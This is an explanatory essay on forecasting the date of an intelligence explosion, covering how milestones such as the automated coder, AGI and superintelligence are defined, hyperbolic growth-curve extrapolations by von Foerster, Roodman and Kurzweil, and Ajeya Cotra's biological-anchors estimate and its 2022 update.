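# Forecasting the Date of an Intelligence Explosion: Why Estimates near 2040 Depend on the Pace of AI Progress

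## Choosing the event to be dated

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of earlier progress happen within months. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a system that is good enough at such work can help design its successor, which can then help more, creating a feedback loop. People were predicting dates for an intelligence explosion long before anything like this loop existed. Several well-known estimates fall near 2040, but they do not all refer to the same event. Some give a date for a machine that can take over programming, some for an upheaval in the world economy, and some for the point where a formula gives infinity. Anyone who wants to compare these dates or produce a new one first has to specify the event being dated.

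### Where the idea comes from

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a history of the debate, traces the word "singularity" to a remark the mathematician John von Neumann made in conversation, which Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. Von Neumann thought that ever-faster technological progress seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. He was talking about technology in general, and the remark as Ulam reported it includes no mechanism or date. Half a century earlier, the historian Henry Adams had extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

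The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord spells out what Good left implicit, that the process repeats. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building than the last. This is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses that term very broadly, to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

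Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, brought the two ideas together. According to Fisher and Severini, in 1983 he published the first statement that a technological singularity was inevitable. In a 1993 paper for NASA he named three drivers: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, and competition, since nobody would want to be second to build such a machine.

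### The events in rough order

Automated coding is the earliest milestone in most forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, calls its version the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company can meet this definition while its engineers still double its output. Suppose it produces ten units of software with engineers and AI together, five with AI alone and two with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers, since that leaves it with five units instead of two. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the milestone more briefly as "full automation of coding", which sounds like a higher bar.

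Automating AI research also requires judgement about which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. The AI Futures Project's milestone here is the superhuman AI researcher, which fully automates coding and matches the best human AI researcher in research judgement. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

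Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. It is the most loosely defined of these terms, so a forecast date for AGI is of little use without the definition behind it. Fisher and Severini require only human-level performance "across a range of different tasks", which a forecaster could judge AI to have reached many years before it matched humans at "nearly all" of them. Lifland and colleagues avoid the term and instead date "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

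Superintelligence is more capable than AGI, but its definition also varies. The AI Futures Project defines it in its model as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, instead compares AI with large organisations of people. A system could be better than every individual chemist and still fall short of a chemical company's whole research division.

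Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Because this definition concerns effects, transformative AI has no fixed place in this sequence. It could come years after AGI if firms and governments adopt AGI slowly, but it could also come before AGI. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost just under a thousand in ten years. They think lower costs alone might industrialise a good deal of mental work, even if the best systems hardly improved.

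Unlike all of these, the intelligence explosion is a period of time, and it is defined by speed. Good placed it after a machine that surpasses humans at everything. Forecasters now tend to place its start earlier, at an AI that is superhuman only at AI research. That AI would be enough to set off the explosion, which would then produce broad superintelligence. This change affects the forecast date because the narrower machine should arrive sooner.

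In popular use, "singularity" means the point after which humans can no longer predict AI-driven change, but in mathematics it means the finite time at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity. Exponential growth has no such point, since a quantity that doubles every year is still finite in every year. But if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the intervals add up to two years, and the quantity passes every finite level within that time. Ord shows that growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something the model leaves out must take over first, so the formula must stop holding before the year it gives for the singularity. Genewein and colleagues note that people nonetheless use "Singularity" for any rapid takeoff,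 including kinds whose mathematics contains no singularity.

### Which date belongs to which event

Most modern forecasts are stated as a median date, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 70% by 2060 has a median date of 2040. The median leaves out the rest of the forecast, including the 30% chance that AGI arrives after 2060 or never.

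The table sets some well-known dates beside their events. One row comes from Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who in 2022 gave 2040 as her median date for transformative AI. Another comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. OpenAI's row is a company's goal, which is weaker evidence than a forecast. The Indian Express mentions the goal in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

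| Whose date | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams (1909) | Technological progress becomes "a straight line to infinity" | By 2025 |
| Ray Kurzweil (2005) | Singularity, as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence | Mid-2040s |
| Ajeya Cotra (2022) | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Survey by Grace and colleagues (2023) | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Automated coder | May 2031 |
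| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| OpenAI (goal) | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Headlines blur these distinctions. The two dates from December 2025 appear in *Will AGI Come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?* (Isshiki, 2026), an article on a Japanese technology site. The title treats 2031 as the date for AGI, but the text gives May 2031 as the date for the automated coder and adds that AGI-like abilities would begin to show around then. The subtitle of the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* puts the intelligence explosion in 2027, but the update mainly forecasts the superhuman AI researcher for that year and gives top-expert-dominating AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The subtitle follows from the forecast only if an intelligence explosion comes soon after the superhuman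 AI researcher.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists other things people may mean by "timelines", including the time until humans are functionally out of the research loop and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He also points out that recursive self-improvement does not begin at one identifiable moment, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest. A forecaster can do the same, provided they specify in advance what would show that this point has been reached.

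### From one event to the next

Takeoff is the interval between a first milestone, such as automated AI research, and far more capable AI. Adding an assumed length of takeoff to the milestone's date gives a date for the far more capable AI. If AGI arrives in 2035 and takeoff lasts one year, the intelligence explosion happens in 2035 and 2036. If takeoff lasts twenty years, far more capable AI arrives in 2055, possibly without an intelligence explosion along the way.

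The December 2025 dates in the table put three years and two months between the automated coder and superintelligence, but Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes how the interval could stretch to decades. A shortage of computing power may hold back AI research, and the time it takes to build factories and change regulations may hold back automation elsewhere. If both constraints are strong, AI improves gradually. Each improvement automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, which makes the next improvement possible. Two people who agree on the date of AGI can therefore still differ by twenty years on when superintelligence will follow.

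When the AGI date and the length of takeoff are both uncertain, adding their medians can give the wrong median date for the explosion. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely in 2030, 2035 or 2060, and takeoff is equally likely to last one, two or twenty years, whichever year AGI arrives. The medians are 2035 and two years, which add up to 2037. But the nine equally likely combinations run from 2031 to 2080, and their median is 2050, thirteen years later, because both distributions have long tails. Real forecasts also have long tails, so a date for the explosion should come from combining the whole distributions.

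### Distance, pace and date

Underneath most of these forecasts lies one line of arithmetic:

remaining time = remaining distance ÷ pace

AI forecasters need to measure distance and pace in the same unit, and they usually use orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 is a distance of two. Forecasters often give pace as a doubling time instead, which is how long a quantity takes to double. A quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so growth of one order of magnitude a year means a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

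Forecasters often count effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. This puts hardware and software progress on one scale. If a developer trains a new model with 100 times the computation of an old one, and better algorithms now reach the same result with a tenth of the computation, effective compute has grown 1,000-fold, or three orders of magnitude.

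Genewein and colleagues estimate the pace on this scale by multiplying three yearly factors: computation per dollar improves about 1.5 times, investment in computing hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. They also cite a higher estimate for algorithms, about 6 times a year, which raises the product to 22.5, or 1.35 orders of magnitude. A hypothetical milestone six orders of magnitude away would be six years off at the lower pace and about four and a half at the higher one, so the disputed algorithm factor alone moves the date by about a year and a half.

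The distance is usually harder to estimate than the pace. Developers can count chips and dollars, but nobody knows how much effective compute it takes to automate a research department. The AI Futures Project at first set the requirement for its automated coder with the help of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Lifland and colleagues now concede that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, until the speed-up reaches the level they expect of an automated coder. This changes how the distance is measured, but forecasters still have to judge how large a speed-up marks the milestone.

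### A hard case

Suppose that AI takes over all AI research at the start of 2034, and that the pace of progress then doubles and stays there. Suppose also that superintelligence would have taken another ten years at the old pace. Is 2034 the year of the intelligence explosion?

Doubling the pace of progress does not meet the definition given at the outset. At double speed, six months bring only one year of progress at the earlier pace, whereas "years within months" needs about two years' progress in six months, a fourfold pace. Ord would still count the case as recursive self-improvement, since his usage covers a loop that merely multiplies the speed of progress. Others set different thresholds. In the pilot survey reported in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, "rapid acceleration" meant a speed-up of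 more than threefold.

The same imagined history therefore gives different dates for different events. The correct forecast is 2034 for fully automated AI research and 2039 for superintelligence, because the ten years of further progress that superintelligence requires at the original pace take only five at double that pace. The intelligence explosion itself has no date in this history unless the pace rises again later.

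The outcome depends mostly on that last condition. In a second version of the story, the pace doubles again each year, reaching twice the old pace in 2034, four times in 2035 and eight times in 2036. The first two years cover six of the ten years of progress needed, and the remaining four take half a year. Superintelligence arrives in mid-2036, and the explosion dates from 2035, when six months first bring two years of progress at the old pace. An observer at the end of 2034 would have seen the same thing in both versions, and could distinguish them only by whether the pace kept rising afterward.

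Something close to the reverse of this case arose in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Human researchers were still in control of the work, so the doubling seems to have come without full automation.

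Whether Anthropic had crossed its line depends on how the line is worded as well as on measurement. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a 1.7-fold acceleration. The total is thus roughly at the line and the part due to AI is below it, with wide error on both. Anthropic maintained in August that its models had not reached the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a stronger view from Cotra, who now works at METR, that Anthropic already appears to be past the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment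 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A forecaster who picks a change of pace as the event would do well to specify the multiple, the period it is measured against, whether only the part due to AI counts, and whose measurement will settle the question.

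## Extending a growth curve to a date

The oldest way to forecast the date of a singularity doesn't require a theory of AI. A forecaster fits a curve to a long record of something that grows, then finds the year in which the curve becomes infinite or passes a threshold. Henry Adams did this with coal. Later forecasters used population, economic output and the price of computation, and their dates depended as much on the shape of the curve they chose as on the data.

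### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, has a constant growth rate. A quantity that starts at N₀ and grows at rate g reaches, after t years,

N(t) = N₀ × e^(gt)

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger:

N(t) = K / (t₀ − t)^k

The forecaster fits K, k and t₀ to the data. At the date t₀ the denominator reaches zero and N becomes infinite. The growth rate at any moment is k divided by the years left until t₀, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

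Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year. If its growth is hyperbolic with k = 1, the curve goes to infinity after 50 years.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 50 | 2.72 | Infinite |

After ten years the two curves differ by only about 2%, and few historical records are accurate enough to show the difference. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how long an observer would have to wait to tell whether the rate of progress is rising, in a model where improvements arrive at random. If each improvement raises the rate of arrival by 1%, their formula implies that the observer must see about 70 improvements to tell a rising rate from a steady one with a 5% chance of error. By then the rate has doubled.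 This observer also knows the starting rate and the size of the possible increase, whereas a real forecaster has to estimate both. As the date approaches in this model, the uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only in proportion to that time.

### World population and 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960. The usual assumption was that crowding slows a population's growth. They argued that humans might be different, since people can communicate and cooperate, and a larger population might therefore protect itself better and grow faster. From 24 estimates covering roughly two thousand years they obtained

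N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, and their formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and they chose Friday the 13th, evidently as a joke, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

The curve fit world population for decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *End of the world in 2026?*, which offers an interactive version of the formula, dates the departure from the curve to around 2000. According to *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017), the seventh billion took 13 years to add, so the population reached 7 billion in about 2012, when the formula predicted about 12 billion. Li and colleagues noted in October 2026 that the population was still finite, a month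 before the formula predicted it would become infinite.

Anyone who compared growth rates could have seen the formula failing about twenty years before the error showed in the total population. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. In 1968 the population was growing faster than the formula required, which was only about 1.7%. But the formula required 2.1% by 1980, 3.7% by 2000 and more than 14% by 2020.

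Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed that population growth would always depend on population size in the same way. They expected technology to support a growing population for at least three more generations, as it had for a hundred, and they were largely right about food. But people began to have fewer children even as they became richer, which the formula did not allow for.

They also tested how the date would have moved with less data. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Because they measured every error against their own date of 2026, the shrinking errors show that the older data lie near the same curve, but are not evidence that the curve will continue.

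Their margin of 5.5 years was also too narrow, even leaving aside the change in fertility. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve with k raised to 1.17 and a doomsday near 2100 also fits reasonably well. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted a more elaborate curve to population and economic data and got 2052, give or take ten years. A later date combined with a larger exponent can fit much the same historical data, so the data alone determine the date only loosely.

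### Gross world product and 2047

Roodman fitted gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population is. His series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400) and ends at $73.6 trillion. The first two data points are 5,000 years apart, and the last two are nine years apart. The early figures are rough, but most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so output before then can be estimated fairly well from population.

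A smooth hyperbola can't represent shocks like the fall of Rome or the Black Death. Roodman therefore added a random component, so that each simulated history includes shocks that affect later growth, while growth still tends to speed up as gross world product rises. One simulated economy exploded by 3000 BCE, and others still had not by 5000 CE. Most of the real observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

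Roodman hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but it remained almost certain. Starting from the 2019 level, the model gives a one in 10⁶⁹ chance that gross world product never explodes. The median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Starting the same model in 10,000 BCE gives a median of 1527. The 16-year margin reflects how precisely the data determine the median if the model has the right form, but the simulations do not cover the possibility that the form is wrong.

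His own test suggests that the model's form is at least partly wrong. He fitted the model to the data up to a given year, predicted the next observation, and repeated this through history. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and the four since 1990 were low, so growth was faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution and has been slower recently. The errors would not cluster like this if the model were correct.

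The forecast date depends heavily on recent growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. In a separate post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he reports that Roodman's model gives a median date of 2043 for reaching 30%. But the model also predicts 7% growth for 2020, because it infers growth from the size of the economy rather than from recent growth. When Davidson makes the model start from 3.5%, the average of the previous twenty years, the date moves to about 2075. When he uses 2%, which is closer to the rate in the richest economies, it moves to about 2110 or later.

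The hyperbolic formula shows why the shift is so large. Roodman's smooth curve has an exponent of about 1.8, so the number of years until the curve reaches infinity is roughly 1.8 divided by the growth rate. That gives about 26 years at 7% growth, 51 at 3.5% and 90 at 2%. Davidson gives his adjusted versions more weight for the next few decades, but he does not claim that they are better models, since the recent period may be unusually slow.

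A curve fitted only to recent data may give no explosion date. *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) uses World Bank figures for 1960 to 2014, in which growth slows from about 3.2% a year in 1980 to 2.7% in 2014 and appears to level off near 2.5%. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, so output would rise more than ninefold by 2100 but never become infinite. The paper also extends the slowdown since 1980 along straight lines, which makes output peak in 2158 or flatten out around 2200. Forecasts for the same economy can therefore show an explosion, steady growth or a ceiling, depending on which years and which curve the forecaster chooses.

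Davidson's explanation for the slowdown supports relying on the recent data. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, fertility fell even as incomes rose, and this loop stopped working. Roodman's model in effect assumes that the loop still works.

### Computation per dollar and 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of a technology instead of a whole economy. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He concluded that the growth was double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such a curve keeps getting steeper but stays finite, so his Singularity is the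 crossing of a threshold. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he considers hyperbolic equations and rejects them because finite matter and energy seem to rule out infinite knowledge.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the route to 2045. In simplified form it goes as follows:

1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion brains, Kurzweil's round figure for the human race, perform 10²⁶.
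2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. By the mid-2040s it buys 10²⁶.
3. By 2030 the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computation, or a billion times $1,000.
4. The computers built each year therefore match all human brains in the early 2030s, and exceed them a billionfold in the mid-2040s.
5. Kurzweil does not consider the first of these changes profound enough to be the Singularity, so he chooses the second.

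AI Impacts finds no clear reason for the last step. If machines with the capacity of the entire human race appear every year from the early 2030s, a disruptive change could well begin then, so a billionfold excess is better read as an upper limit. The argument also depends on the software being ready in time. Kurzweil expected it to come from brain scanning and modelling, but he never put software progress on the same timeline as hardware progress.

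The date depends heavily on the doubling time continuing to shrink. The appendix fits this formula to the twentieth-century machines, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve predicts that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 and 10²⁶ in 2049, four years later than 2045. That is an increase of ten orders of magnitude, or about 33 doublings, and the doubling time falls from roughly eleven months to eight over the period. If the doubling time were a constant one year from 2023, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ until 2056.

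Kurzweil's later figures imply an even slower pace. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates on his work, he cites a 75-quadrillion-fold gain in computation per dollar since 1939. That is 56 doublings in about 85 years, or one every 18 months. At that pace, the 33 doublings from 2023 would take until about 2073. According to the NZ Herald, Kurzweil explained in 2024 why he thought the Singularity was only 20 years away by showing a steady diagonal line covering the same 85 years. A straight line on a logarithmic chart means a constant doubling time, but the 2005 calculation needed the line to bend upward.

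Kurzweil has kept the date but changed his description of the event. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote. According to Penguin's description of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, people who connect their brains to AI by 2045 will enhance their intelligence a millionfold. The two figures measure different quantities and can't be compared directly, but the change makes it hard to say what evidence would move the date. The roboticist Hans Moravec's date of 2040 also rests on comparing computers with the brain.

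### What a curve can describe without its endpoint

A hyperbola can describe growth in the years before its endpoint even if the predicted endpoint is wrong. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) covers only the years 1 to 1973. Over that period, a hyperbola describes both population and output per person above subsistence, whether or not output later becomes infinite. A single hyperbola can also produce both thousands of years of near-stagnation and the sudden takeoff that followed, so what are often seen as two separate eras may not need separate explanations.

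Economic theory gives some support to this shape. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Twice the inputs, used twice as productively, give four units of output. Four times as much investment then adds four units to each factor instead of one, taking each from two to six. Output rises to 36, so it grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy invests in it. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical version of his work, Roodman (2026) argues that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than constant growth.

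Johansen and Sornette interpret their date, 2052, as a transition to a new kind of behaviour, not as a real infinity. Roodman points out that real innovations take time to spread, and Li and colleagues prove that in their model of AI improving AI, any fixed delay before improvements take effect prevents an infinite result. Growth can still become extremely fast. It can also reverse, as it did when Roodman added natural resources to a simulation and the growing economy used them up.

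Davidson accepts that Roodman's model shows growth could accelerate dramatically, but he thinks it is little help in predicting when AI would make that happen. Advanced AI could restart the old loop by taking the place of the extra people. Roodman's curve assumes that the loop is already running, so it gives no estimate of when AI will be able to restart the loop.

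## Estimating the computing power needed: how one forecast reached 2040

Curves fitted to economic history don't show when AI will be able to do a researcher's work. Some forecasters have addressed that question directly by estimating how much computation a machine needs to match a human brain and when somebody could afford it. This approach produced two well-known forecasts of 2040, Hans Moravec's in 1999 and Ajeya Cotra's in 2022. Cotra's is better documented because she published her numbers and her reasons for changing them.

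### Moravec and the missing cost

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with the retina, which detects edges and movement much as a computer vision program does. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match it. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s and predicted that robots would reach human-level intelligence in 2040.

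Cotra thinks comparisons of this kind leave out the large amount of computation needed to train an AI. In 2021 she told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that earlier forecasters tended to expect AGI once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, which gave them dates between 2010 and 2030. But a fast computer also needs the right program. Developers of modern AI find that program through training, in which they adjust a model's parameters over a vast number of examples. Training can take enormously more computation than a computer as powerful as the brain performs in a year of ordinary running.

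### The event and its stand-in

In *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated how much computing power the search would need. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, which she defined as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. This is not a singularity, because steady doubling never reaches infinity, and it doesn't require AI to improve itself.

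As a stand-in for this event, her model forecasts the year in which somebody could afford to train a single AI model that would transform the economy if people ran copies of it everywhere. Transformative AI could come earlier if a collection of narrower models were enough, or later if developers had the computation but lacked suitable data or training environments.

### From the brain to a training requirement

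The calculation starts with a report by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith on the computing power of the brain. He measured it in floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs. Each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten operations. Across all the brain's synapses, this comes to about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Neurons may also do complicated things internally, but the brain has about a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. Each neuron's internal work would therefore have to take more than a thousand times as many operations as a synapse's to make up most of the total.

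Cotra then estimated how much larger or smaller than a brain a transformative model would be. She thought it might be ten times smaller because it would not need every human ability. But human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. She compared cameras with eyes, and solar panels with leaves, which capture sunlight less efficiently but take far fewer resources to make. She therefore added a couple of orders of magnitude, which left her with a model ten times the size of the brain, at 10¹⁶ operations per second.

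The next step is to estimate how much training a model of this size needs:

training computation = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle term, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is how long a model must act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. (It differs from the time horizon defined earlier, which measures the tasks a finished model can complete.) A language model gets feedback after each word it predicts, so its horizon is about a second. A model that learns the game *StarCraft* only from wins and losses must play for ten minutes to get one data point. In evolution, one data point takes an animal's lifetime.

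Nobody knew which of these a transformative model would resemble, so Cotra used three versions, with short, medium and long horizons. The short version covers horizons from one second to about 1,000 seconds, with a central value of about 32. Her median for the number of data points, which she extrapolated from the way language models' needs grow with their size, was about 22 trillion. Multiplying these together gives

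10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ operations

This is tens of millions of times the computation used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. If each data point took a year instead of 32 seconds, the requirement would be a million times larger, at about 7 × 10³⁶. Across Cotra's three versions, the requirement ranges from roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸.

She surrounded these neural-network anchors with three others that make different assumptions about learning:

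- The lifetime anchor counts only the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second the total is about 10²⁴.
- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the brains of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons, on the assumption that developers must repeat evolution's whole search. It is the most demanding of the six.
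- The genome anchor lies conceptually between them. It assumes that developers must find something with as much information as the human genome, but can search for it as efficiently as they train ordinary models.

### Weighing the anchors

How much weight each anchor deserves is a matter of judgement, and most of the criticism Cotra received was about the weights. She gave little weight to the lifetime anchor, partly because existing models needed far more practice than people do at nearly everything, and there was little time left for that to change. The report also assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the anchor's 10²⁴ operations would have cost $10 million, and she thought somebody would probably have built transformative AI already if it were that cheap. She discounted cheaper possibilities more heavily, and stopped discounting at around $30 billion. Critics who expected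 AI within about five years objected that this rule nearly excluded their view from the start. She also gave less weight to the genome anchor because the closest existing techniques had not worked well.

As a check, she gave all six anchors equal weight. The median moved little, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years changed a good deal. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives a similar result, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. So the weights matter much more for estimating the probability of transformative AI within ten years than for estimating the median.

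### From a requirement to a year

Three trends determine when developers can afford a given requirement.

Cotra assumed that the most anyone would spend on a training run would rise quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two and a half years until it reached 1% of the economy's output, about $1 trillion, around 2050. After that, it would grow only as fast as the economy.

For hardware, she assumed the computation a dollar buys would also double every two and a half years. That amount had grown by twelve orders of magnitude over the previous 75 years, and she guessed it would grow by only six more over the following 80.

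She considered her estimate of algorithmic progress the weakest part of the forecast. She relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on a transformative model because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that nobody has yet trained a model to do, and they may have to solve several partly separate problems. In her forecast, the computation needed halved roughly every two and a half years, though the rate differed between anchors.

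The table combines the three trends. It simplifies the report by using one rate for algorithms and leaving out the eventual slowdown in hardware and algorithms.

| Year | Largest training budget | Operations per dollar | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | $4 billion | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 16 | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2035 | $16 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 64 | 7 × 10³⁰ |
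| 2040 | $64 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 256 | 4 × 10³² |
| 2045 | $256 billion | 1 × 10²⁰ | 1,024 | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| 2050 | $1 trillion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 4,096 | 2 × 10³⁶ |

Each of the three factors grows fourfold in five years, so effective compute grows 64-fold, or about 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. The short-horizon requirement of 7 × 10³⁰ becomes affordable in 2035. The year-long requirement of 7 × 10³⁶ becomes affordable in about 2053, or later if progress in hardware or algorithms has slowed by then. A millionfold difference in the requirement therefore moves the date by only about 18 years.

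To get a probability for each year, Cotra treated each anchor as a distribution of possible requirements. She combined the distributions according to their weights, and the result covered about 22 orders of magnitude. The chance that a transformative model is affordable by a given year is the share of the combined distribution below that year's effective compute. She then reduced this figure to allow for the chance that none of the anchors would be enough, which she put at 10% in 2020, falling to 3% by 2100. For example, if half the distribution lies below 3 × 10³⁴, the amount developers can afford in 2045, the probability for 2045 would be 50% before the reduction and about 46% after it.

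Her own weights gave a median near 2050. She put about 15% on transformative AI by 2036, a little less than the 20% in the spreadsheet she used in her interview with Filan. When she raised the spreadsheet's starting budget from $1 billion to $100 billion during the interview, the chance of transformative AI within five years rose from 3% to 10%. When she had budgets double every year instead of every two and a half years, the chance by 2036 rose from 20% to 25%.

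### The 2022 update

In August 2022 Cotra published new dates, about ten years earlier at the median.

| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | 2020 view | 2022 view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

Her probability for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which triples the odds. She called the numbers volatile and said she would not be surprised if they moved a lot again.

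The first reason she gave was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of machine-learning research and engineering. If human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, for example, AI developers that made their field ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of science, so the first milestone is closer, but getting from there to an AI scientist quickly depends on much faster progress afterwards.

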